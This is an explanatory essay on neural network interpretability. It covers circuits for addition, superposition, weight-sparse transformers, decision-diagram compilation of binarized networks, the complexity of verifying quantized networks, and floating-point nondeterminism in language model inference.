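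For 36 + 59, researchers found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. The other route computes the last digit, with a feature for 6 + 9 feeding one for sums that end in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

The last-digit route is addition modulo 10, but its features resemble a memorised table of one-digit sums more than positions on a circle. Circular representations may still underlie those features. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers and found components that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Their results are consistent with a version of the Clock.

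When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the trace for 95 contained the same features as before. The model's own account of its method can be wrong, so tracing an answer requires looking at the activations.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature is labelled correctly.

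Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. Their method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why attention goes where it does. The substitute also doesn't match the original exactly, so they fill the gaps with error terms they can't interpret. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. For the small transformer, by comparison, a formula with five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

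### Variables that are almost symbols

A number inside a network can come close to being a symbol. Researchers have studied this in small networks, using tasks that depend on a number the input never states, such as reading a row of marks and then producing a row of the same length. A programmer would store the count in a variable. To test whether a network has such a variable, researchers look for a combination of activations that could be storing the count, copy its value from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as it would in the programmer's version.

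The network sometimes matches the program very closely, sometimes approximately, and sometimes not at all. Researchers have to look at combinations of neurons rather than single ones to find a match. Recurrent networks, which keep a running state as they read, can develop number variables that work much like a program's, except that they are graded. Transformers with few layers solve the same tasks very differently, without keeping a running count.

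So continuous weights can produce something close to the discrete variables of a program. Whether they do depends partly on the network's design, even for the same task.

### The domain or the matrices

These cases show that numeric weights are not always opaque, since a network made entirely of floating-point numbers follows a method that fits on a page. They also give 1a3orn's argument some support, because researchers could describe addition much more completely in a network that did nothing else than in one that also handles citations and rhyming poems. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that even switching to other modular operations makes exact analysis harder, because not all of them have a neat mathematical method for a network to learn.

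But the domain can't be the whole explanation. A programmer can write the function Nanda's network computes as (a + b) mod 113, and anyone who knows the notation understands it at once. Experts needed considerable effort to understand how the network computes it, and left one layer unexplained. The task also stayed the same throughout training, but at pass 1,400 the matrices held memorised examples instead of the circular method.

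A commenter under 1a3orn's post raised this objection, agreeing that inherently readable alternatives seemed hopeless but disputing that networks are hard to interpret only because of the domain. The commenter argued that trained networks are also strange and messy, with superposition, misleading appearances and confused representations that make them hard to divide into understandable parts. 1a3orn accepted the criticism and said the post was meant to suggest that interpretability is possible but hard. Other commenters proposed building systems from separate modules, such as one that models the world and another that chooses actions. 1a3orn supported this but expected limits to how modular a capable system could be.

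People could write the one-line program for modular addition because they already knew the rule. 1a3orn made the related point in the comments that it seems possible to convert any ReLU network into a decision tree that gives exactly the same answers, though the tree might be enormous. For many tasks, the algorithms that learn decision trees would never find that tree. Nobody has a short rule for predicting human text, so we can't infer from modular addition how readable a language model made of other parts would be. Researchers can learn more about the effect of structure by training different kinds of system on the same task and comparing how well each one performs and how much of it they can explain.

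## Transformers with most weights set to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares two kinds of transformer trained on Python code. Both used floating-point weights, but in one kind nearly all the weights were zero. A weight of zero is the same as no connection, so each neuron in those networks had only a few connections. The researchers wanted to discourage superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions.

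### Three features in two units

Suppose two units must store three facts about a sentence: whether it mentions a city, whether it gives a date, and whether it contains computer code. Each fact gets two numbers, the coordinates of one of three points spaced evenly around a circle.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| City | 1 | 0 |
| Date | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The units hold the sum of the pairs for the features present. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each unit by the feature's number for that unit and adds the two results. If a sentence mentions only a city, the units hold 1 and 0. Reading them back gives 1 for city and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero, so the output matches the input exactly. The forum post *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* works through a similar case and writes the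 calculation as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here x lists the features, W contains the numbers in the table, and b is a list of biases, all zero in this example.

If a sentence mentions a city and a date, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87. The network then correctly reads back zero for code, but it reads back 0.5 for both city and date, which is half their original strength. If all three features are present, the pairs cancel and the network reads back zero for all three. Researchers call these errors interference.

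Interference matters more when features often occur together. If each of three features appears independently in half of all sentences, half of all sentences contain at least two of them. If each appears in 1%, only about 3 sentences in 10,000 do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition to work: few features are active at once, and the network can tolerate small errors. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, the networks could store more than two, though with some interference.

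Superposition makes single units hard to interpret. Unit 1 is at −0.5 if the sentence contains a date or code, and at 0.5 if it contains a city together with either of them. No short description fits it, but anyone who knows which combinations of the two units to look at can recover all three features. In a real network, nobody knows the combinations in advance. One common way to search for them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many features found by such methods stand for one thing much more clearly than single neurons do. But neurons may be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the neurons of ordinary language models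 gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues tried to get features into separate units from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. Training began with all the weights in use, and the number allowed to be non-zero fell gradually, usually over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero could become non-zero again if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The researchers also limited activations to about 1 non-zero value in 4.

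Limiting connections instead of units takes away much of the benefit of superposition. The table above contains five non-zero numbers, while three units with one feature each would need only three. A network that can have many units but few non-zero weights therefore does better with a separate unit for each feature.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether this made the networks easier to explain. In each task, the network has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. One task requires it to track whether a variable holds a string or a set, since `+=` comes next for a string and `.add` for a set.

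For each task, they then searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. A separate training procedure selected which units to keep, with a penalty for each unit kept. It froze every discarded unit at its average activation over the training data, which keeps the unit's usual effect on the rest of the network but removes information about the current input. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, roughly what a network would get by giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time.

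The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting its connections. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the network depended on those units.

Both models used floating-point weights, so number format can't explain this difference. They also performed the same tasks, which suggests that task size isn't the whole explanation for the difficulty of interpretation.

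### Closing a string

A Python string can begin with a single or double quotation mark, but it must end with the same one. The researchers' circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is the smallest piece they could isolate, such as one neuron or one of the numbers that pass between layers.

Two neurons near the input do the first step. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

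The second step happens in an attention head, the part of a transformer that copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The head selects where to copy from by comparing a number at the current position, called the query, with a number at each earlier position, called the key. In this circuit the query is nearly constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head copies from the opening quotation mark. The number it copies, called the value, comes from the second neuron. A positive value makes the network predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single mark.

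This circuit passes two of the tests of inspectability. People can say what each neuron stands for on this task, and they can trace an answer from the opening mark to the closing one. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across all the training data.

Understanding a circuit at this level took a researcher about a day of work. The researchers did it for only three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Two of them were harder to isolate than the third. For instance, the main parts of the circuit that tracks a variable's type have 100 connections to the rest of the network.

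### A failure on long lists

In another task, the network must close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages this signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on the list's length. Suppose a flat list has one opening bracket in 20 tokens (the words or pieces of text that the model processes) and a nested list has two. The averages are 0.05 and 0.10, so a cut-off of 0.07 separates them. But if the nested list runs to 100 tokens, its average drops to 0.02, and the network would probably wrongly close it with a single bracket.

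Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The researchers also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list would raise the average, and the network then closed the flat list with two brackets instead of one. These tests are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers used the explanation to find mistakes they had not seen before.

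The failure on long lists also shows a possible drawback of storing information in the size of a number. Averaging over more text weakens the signal for depth, while a symbol for "nested" would stay the same however long the list was. The researchers tried forcing every activation in their circuits to take one of two values. The circuits often still worked, though the results were noisy, and some nodes seemed to need more than two values. One node in the bracket circuit had three values, one each for text outside any list, in a list, and in a list within a list.

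### When a circuit misrepresents the network

A small circuit that does the task may not do it the way the whole network does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then applied the pruning procedure to a nonsensical task. After "when rita went to the woods," the network had to output "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, even though there was no reason for the network to contain a circuit for this task. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

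Another of his tests used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but in every sentence used for pruning the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed with a shortcut, choosing the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's. The full network was right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Drori pruned it 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and failed almost completely when both people were of the same sex.

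Drori blames the pruning and says his results have little bearing on sparse training itself. He also set discarded units to zero, and thinks setting them to their average might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. Gao and colleagues concede that their own check is imperfect. A stricter check would replace each discarded unit's value with values it had on other inputs, since an irrelevant unit should make no difference whatever its value. In their early experiments, this check was much harder to pass. Drori's objection applies less to the bracket circuit than to most, because predictions based on it held for the full network.

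### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid pruning by asking what a single weight does across all the text a network handles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed most, and showed those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One successful guess was that the current token is "import" or "from".

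To test a guess, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the function indicated it mattered. This had to recover at least 75% of the loss caused by removing the weight. Switching it on only in the other places could recover no more than 25%. They also rejected functions that applied to more than half of the text, since a function that applied everywhere would recover all of the loss without explaining what the weight does.

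They ran this on OpenAI's sparse Python model, on a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained with the same design, and on Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used for the guess | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
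| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For about one in eight weights in the dense models, a language model can find a description that passes on the text used to guess it, which is why a control was necessary. Many of those descriptions also pass on one sample of new text, but hardly any pass reliably across ten samples. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, where sparsity raised the share of reliably explained weights from 1.5% to 9.6%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column of its results. Changing the language model that guesses the descriptions moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

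Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable explanation. Some of them may have a clear role that the functions couldn't express, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't detect, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. The weights that passed are only partly explained, since the functions describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

### The cost of scattered zeros

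In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes sparse weights as a simple way to ensure that a network's parts interact sparsely, but "at a terrible cost". One drawback is that, if the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the predictions worse, though it also makes the circuits smaller. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives better predictions and smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

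A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same ability. This is surprising at first, because a chip that skipped the multiplications by zero ought to be faster.

The zeros are hard to skip efficiently because they are unstructured, meaning that they can fall anywhere in a matrix. GPUs multiply matrices quickly because they have circuits called tensor cores, which process rectangular blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, tensor cores can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the other arithmetic units together can do about 60 trillion. If 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 non-zero weights and more than 32,000 zeros. The chip can process the whole block with the tensor cores, or pick out the 33 non-zero weights and process them with the slower units. The researchers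 found that picking them out was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

Tensor cores can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with at least two in every group of four weights. In theory this doubles the speed, but in tests by Gao and colleagues the gain was usually smaller. A chip designed for scattered zeros would still need wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense design uses for arithmetic. They conclude that sparse models of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

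Much of the calculation in training also stays dense, because the procedure computes a possible change for every weight, including those currently at zero, to decide which to keep. The researchers did not use routines that skip zeros in training because their training methods weren't suited to them. Many neurons also stopped contributing anything during training. The researchers think better methods could save a good deal of computation, but they don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

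### Sparse versions of existing models

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, since sparse models are unlikely to replace the large dense ones. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every stage. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded good predictions from hybrids that began in one model and finished in the other, so the two had to do similar things at each stage.

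For the string task, the researchers found a node in the sparse model that stored the type of quotation mark. When they changed the type from double to single and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. Changing another node, which tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect on the dense model. Both models had only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

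Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They replace a weight matrix W with the product of two mostly zero matrices. This adds a layer of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. For example, if 100 outputs all depend on the sum of the same 100 inputs, W needs 10,000 weights, one for each input-output pair. A single intermediate unit that computes the sum and passes it on needs only 200, one for each input and output.

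The product usually only approximates W. Finding the best A and B for a given number of non-zero entries is NP-hard, so the method improves each in turn while holding the other fixed. It fits the product to W's outputs on a sample of real text, so that the approximation is most accurate on the kinds of inputs the model receives in practice.

A few thousand tokens of text were enough to closely match one matrix in GPT-2 Small, a dense OpenAI model from 2019. Methods that train a substitute for the original calculation needed about a million tokens. The resulting circuits also had fewer connections on all four tasks tested. To check that this came from sparsity, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix exactly into two dense matrices in two ways. Both splits needed more connections to do the same tasks.

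They then replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, leaving about 27 million non-zero weights, roughly a third of the original. The small errors in each matrix added up, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the non-zero values lowered it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model of similar sparsity trained from scratch by the OpenAI method.

| Method | Tokens of text used | Loss |
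|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition and further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

Decomposition and training from scratch produced about equally good circuits on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit barely reduced the performance of the model trained from scratch, while the decomposition's circuits still worked. But only about 68% of the weights in the model trained from scratch were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The comparison shows that decomposition takes far less compute at moderate sparsity, but not whether it can produce circuits as clean as the one for closing strings.

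Yan and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices. They examined what individual units respond to for only six units, all from GPT-2 Small. Four of the six, from a circuit for comparing numbers, seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. The decomposition can also give different units for the same matrix when the sample texts or starting values change, so a readable unit may reflect one way of rewriting the weights rather than how the network divides up its computation.

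## Networks with integer weights

The sparse transformers had few connections, but each remaining weight could be any floating-point number. A network with integer weights can keep all its connections, but each weight has only a few possible values. For a single neuron, we can calculate exactly how much this restriction helps.

### Two neurons with the same formula

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, describe a neuron with three yes-or-no inputs. It outputs yes if

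1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

A neuron with whole-number weights gives the same answers. It outputs yes if

A + B − C ≥ 1

| A | B | C | Total with decimals | Total with integers | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | no |
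| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | yes |

When C is false, the answer is yes if A or B is true. When C is true, the answer is yes only if both are. As a logical formula, this is

(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)

A shorter description is that at least two of the statements "A", "B" and "not C" must be true. This description is enough to explain the neuron's answers without the decimals.

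The same works for a model that calculates probabilities. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a classifier that estimates the probability that a patient is pregnant from three medical tests, and answers yes if it is at least 90%. A small graph of yes-or-no tests gives the same answer for all eight combinations of results. Darwiche treats every such classifier as a set of logical formulas, whatever numbers it uses internally, and works out the reason for each answer from the formulas. For example, when A is true and B and C are false, Shi and colleagues' neuron answers yes, and the reason is "A and not C", because changing B would make no difference.

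We turn the integer neuron into a decision diagram by testing one input at a time and tracking what the remaining inputs still have to add up to. If A and B are both true, the answer is yes, because C can subtract only 1. If both are false, the answer is no. If exactly one is true, the answer depends on C. It doesn't matter which one is true, so both paths lead to the same test of C. The diagram has four tests: one for A, two for B and one for C.

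Paths that rejoin like this keep a diagram small, and integer weights make it easy to see which paths can rejoin. After either "A but not B" or "B but not A", the integer neuron needs −C to be at least 0. The decimal neuron needs −1.05C to be at least −0.63 in one case and −0.43 in the other. The two decimal conditions have the same effect, but a program needs some computation to detect that.

### How large a diagram can get

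Shi and colleagues give two upper limits on the number of nodes in a neuron's diagram. For a neuron with n inputs and any real weights, the limit is on the order of 2^(n/2). If the weights and the threshold are integers, a second limit applies, on the order of nW, where W is the sum of their absolute values.

The limit for real weights comes from the middle of the diagram. Each test can double the number of different situations, so k tests can produce up to 2^k. But when m inputs remain, they have only 2^m combinations, which a threshold can separate in at most 2^m + 1 ways. The diagram therefore widens for the first half of the inputs and narrows for the second half.

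With integer weights, each situation can be described by one whole number, the total that the remaining inputs must reach. This number has only about 2W possible values, so no level of the diagram can be wider than that, however many inputs there are.

For 100 inputs, 2^(n/2) is about 1.1 quadrillion. If all the weights are 1 and the threshold is 50, then W is 150 and nW is 15,000. The values for 2^(n/2) and nW leave out constant factors, and a particular diagram may be much smaller.

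When every weight is 1 or −1, the neuron checks whether at least k of n conditions are true. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds the diagram for such a check as a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. Checking for at least 50 of 100 conditions takes 2,550 nodes. The clinic's policy of referring patients with at least 8 of 15 symptoms would take 6,435 separate rules, but the diagram needs only 64 nodes.

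These savings come from small numbers, not from whole numbers as such. Multiplying the decimal neuron's weights and threshold by 100 gives integer weights of 115, 95 and −105 and an integer threshold of 52, but W is then 367, compared with 4 for the neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Each further decimal place makes W ten times larger.

The same applies to floating-point weights, because each is an integer multiplied by a power of two. A 32-bit float has 24 binary digits of precision, so for 100 such weights of similar size, W can reach about 1.7 billion and nW about 170 billion. Storing the weights as 32-bit integers and using the full range would gain nothing.

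Shi and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits. They trained a single neuron to distinguish 0 from 1 in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, which gave it 256 inputs. It was 98.6% accurate on average with weights rounded to two digits, and about 97.8% with one digit. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, and at five digits, all ten attempts to build one ran out of memory. For this task, most of the digits in the weights made the neuron harder to analyse and hardly improved its accuracy.

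### From a neuron to a network

If every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, a network of such neurons is a large logical formula made of small ones. Even if each neuron has a small diagram, the network's diagram may be large, because joining two diagrams with AND can produce one whose size is the product of theirs. Joining ten diagrams of 100 nodes could produce one of 10²⁰ nodes.

No fast method is likely to produce a small decision diagram for every network. Networks of neurons with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can represent any logical formula, and a program can quickly check from a decision diagram whether any input makes the output yes. A fast method that always gave a small diagram could therefore be used to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

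Some networks have manageable diagrams. Shi and colleagues trained a small image network to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. It had two layers in which each neuron covered a small patch, followed by a single output neuron. The neurons had smooth outputs during training, which the researchers then replaced with steps from 0 to 1. The network was 98.74% accurate. They compiled it into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the ordinary decision diagram, with 5,900 nodes.

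Nobody could take in 5,900 nodes at once, but a program can use them to answer questions about all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. For one image of a 0, it found that three white pixels guaranteed the network would answer 0, whatever the values of the other 253 pixels. When the researchers filled in those 253 pixels to look like a 1, the network still answered 0. They concluded that the network had learned only which pixels best separated the training images, not what makes a 0 different from a 1.

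They also trained two networks of the same design to distinguish 1 from 2, starting from different random weights.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in its diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Pixel changes needed to flip the answer, average over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| The same, for the hardest image to flip | 27 | 13 |
| The same, average over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

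The accuracies differ by little more than one percentage point, but the first network is much harder to fool. Ordinary testing cannot measure averages over every possible image, and a program can calculate them only because the diagram makes counting easy.

The weights in these image networks were real numbers, not integers. Compiling the neurons was still feasible because each had few inputs. The network could be converted into a logical formula because its inputs and activations were all 0 or 1, so discrete activations mattered more here than discrete weights.

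### Questions that remain hard

Turning a neuron into a diagram makes it easier to count the inputs that produce a yes, but harder to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an answer. Barceló and colleagues also considered the easier task of checking whether a given set guarantees the answer. This can be done quickly for both diagrams and single neurons, but it is coNP-complete for deep networks, which means no known method is fast in every case.

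Barceló and colleagues also proved that some explanation questions are harder for deeper networks. They used a finer classification than the standard complexity classes, which put shallow and deep networks in the same category.

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to statements such as "the bank would have refused this loan even if the applicant had earned more". It formalizes them as a search for the largest change to an input that leaves the answer the same. A program can find that change in polynomial time for a single neuron or a decision diagram, but the problem is NP-complete for a network with several layers.

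All these questions range over every possible input, and almost none of the 2²⁵⁶ images looks like a digit, which is why three pixels could count as a complete explanation. We could instead require an explanation to hold only for realistic inputs, but then we need a second model to judge which inputs are realistic. According to *Hard to Explain* (2024), if that second model is a neural network with several layers, it determines how hard the whole problem is, so explaining a single neuron's answer becomes as hard as explaining a deep network's.

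### Exact checks of binarized networks

In a binarized network, the weights and the neurons' outputs are −1 or 1. Some versions also allow weights of 0. Engineers use these networks in small devices because they need little memory and the hardware can replace most of the arithmetic with operations on single bits.

Zhang and colleagues built a tool that converts binarized networks into exactly equivalent decision diagrams. These networks usually rescale each neuron's total with real numbers, but the neuron outputs only −1 or 1, so its output depends on whether at least k of n conditions are true. The tool diagrams each layer, joins the diagrams, and can then count the inputs that the network misclassifies in a chosen region, such as all the images that differ from a given one in at most a few pixels.

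Their tool handled networks with up to 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks of layers. An earlier method that learned the diagram by querying the network had handled 64 inputs and 5 hidden neurons. The new tool was also 5 to 1,340 times faster than a method that only estimated the counts. But a network with 200 hidden neurons is tiny by current standards, and the tool examines it one region at a time.

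Other methods look for a single error instead of counting errors. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) check whether any small change to a given input can make the network misclassify it. They write the network as linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers for such problems usually start by allowing fractions, because that version is much faster to solve, and then narrow the answer down.

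This works badly for neurons with thresholds. Take a neuron that outputs 1 if at least 50 of its 100 inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. Two inequalities express this, with y as the output:

inputs on ≥ 50y

inputs on ≤ 49 + 51y

If 25 inputs are on, y must be 0. But if the solver allows fractions, y can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the neuron can be half on when it should be off. Each layer adds more false values to those it receives, until we can learn very little about the real network from the fractional version.

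Kim and Luedtke note that the ordinary formulation is often hard to solve, even though every weight is −1, 0 or 1. They reduce the problem by working forward one layer at a time. For example, if no allowed change to the input can alter a neuron's output, the solver can fix that output in advance. This let them verify networks against larger changes than earlier methods of the same kind could within a time limit.

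### Proofs that fail after rounding

Quantized networks fall between full floating-point precision and single bits, usually storing their numbers in 4 to 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, mention Tesla's Autopilot hardware as an example of a system designed to run 8-bit networks. Engineers typically train a network at higher precision and then round its numbers, so what they proved about the original network may not hold for the rounded one.

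Rounding the fire alarm's weights changes its behavior. With weights of 0.9, 0.7 and −1.3 and a bias of −0.5, the alarm never sounds in test mode. Rounded to whole numbers, the weights become 1, 1 and −1, and the bias becomes −1 or 0, depending on how the computer rounds halves. When there is both smoke and heat during a test, the total is now 0 or 1, so the alarm sounds.

Henzinger and colleagues cite research that found such discrepancies in networks used in practice. The difference between exact arithmetic and 32-bit floats can matter too. Jia and Rinard took a network that a checker had proved robust in exact arithmetic and constructed inputs that the floating-point version misclassified.

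A proof has to cover the arithmetic the device uses, and low precision can make this harder for the usual tools. With exact arithmetic, a ReLU has two straight pieces, one flat and one sloping, and methods for linear equations handle these well. With 8 bits, the sloping piece becomes a staircase with up to 256 steps. Henzinger and colleagues found ways to check quantized networks more than a thousand times faster than existing tools, but they also argued that the problem itself is harder than with exact arithmetic.

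Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists think it is much larger than NP. Verifying networks with exact arithmetic is only NP-complete, so they concluded that quantization makes verification harder.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, accept the theorem but dispute this conclusion. The theorem allows the property to refer to individual bits of the output, and it treats the number of bits as a separate part of the problem. Since 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, a short problem can require numbers a million bits long. Henzinger and colleagues' proof relies on this exponential growth in length. A network that is already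 quantized has all its weights written out in full, so such cases cannot arise.

| Network | Linear conditions on inputs and outputs | Conditions on single bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, no rounding | NP-complete | – |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights with a separately stated fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights with a separately stated floating-point format, fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
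| Exact weights with any separately stated floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

A fixed-point number is an integer with the decimal point in an agreed place. Only in the last row might the problem be harder with floating-point numbers than with integers. To add two floats of very different sizes, a computer has to shift one to line up their digits, and Alsmann and colleagues could not rule out that unlimited shifts make the problem harder than PSPACE. This matters little for real hardware, where the format is fixed.

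Verification is NP-complete for the networks that people deploy, whether or not their weights are integers. This result covers ordinary layered networks. Graph neural networks, which process nodes and the links between them, appear to be harder to verify. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) proves PSPACE-completeness for properties expressed with linear constraints.

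### Sums that depend on their order

Integers have a clearer advantage when many processors share the work of adding. A 32-bit float can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴), but just above that it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 after rounding, and adding another 1 does the same. If the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 16,777,218. Integer addition gives 16,777,218 in either order, as long as no total is too large for the format.

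A GPU splits a long sum among its threads and combines their partial totals. How it groups the numbers depends partly on the size of the job, which depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. As a result, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always picks the highest-scoring token.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes differences between runs to arithmetic, not chance. Numbers are added in a different order when requests share a batch than when a request runs alone, so the scores differ in their last digits. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which the model picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, after which the rest of the text may also differ. It also cites the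 company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified the effect of batch size as a primary reason most commercial language models seem nondeterministic to users.

Numerical precision makes a large difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with the model always outputting the highest-scoring token.

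| Format | Binary digits of precision | Adding 1 first has no effect at | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 16,777,216 | nearly perfect |
| FP16 | 11 | 2,048 | moderate variation |
| BF16 | 8 | 256 | substantial instability |

Accuracy also varied more for reasoning models than for others.

Floating-point sums can change with the order of addition, which makes a model's answers harder to trace. Someone who wants to explain a strange output has to run the model again and record its activations, and the second run may not produce the same output. Integer sums would remove this source of variation. Floating-point sums are also repeatable if the software always adds in the same order, but then it can't choose the fastest order for each batch.

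### Language models with three weight values

Ternary language models restrict most of their weights to −1, 0 and 1. The best-known is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text. The 1.58 in its name is about log₂ 3, the number of bits of information in a choice among three values.

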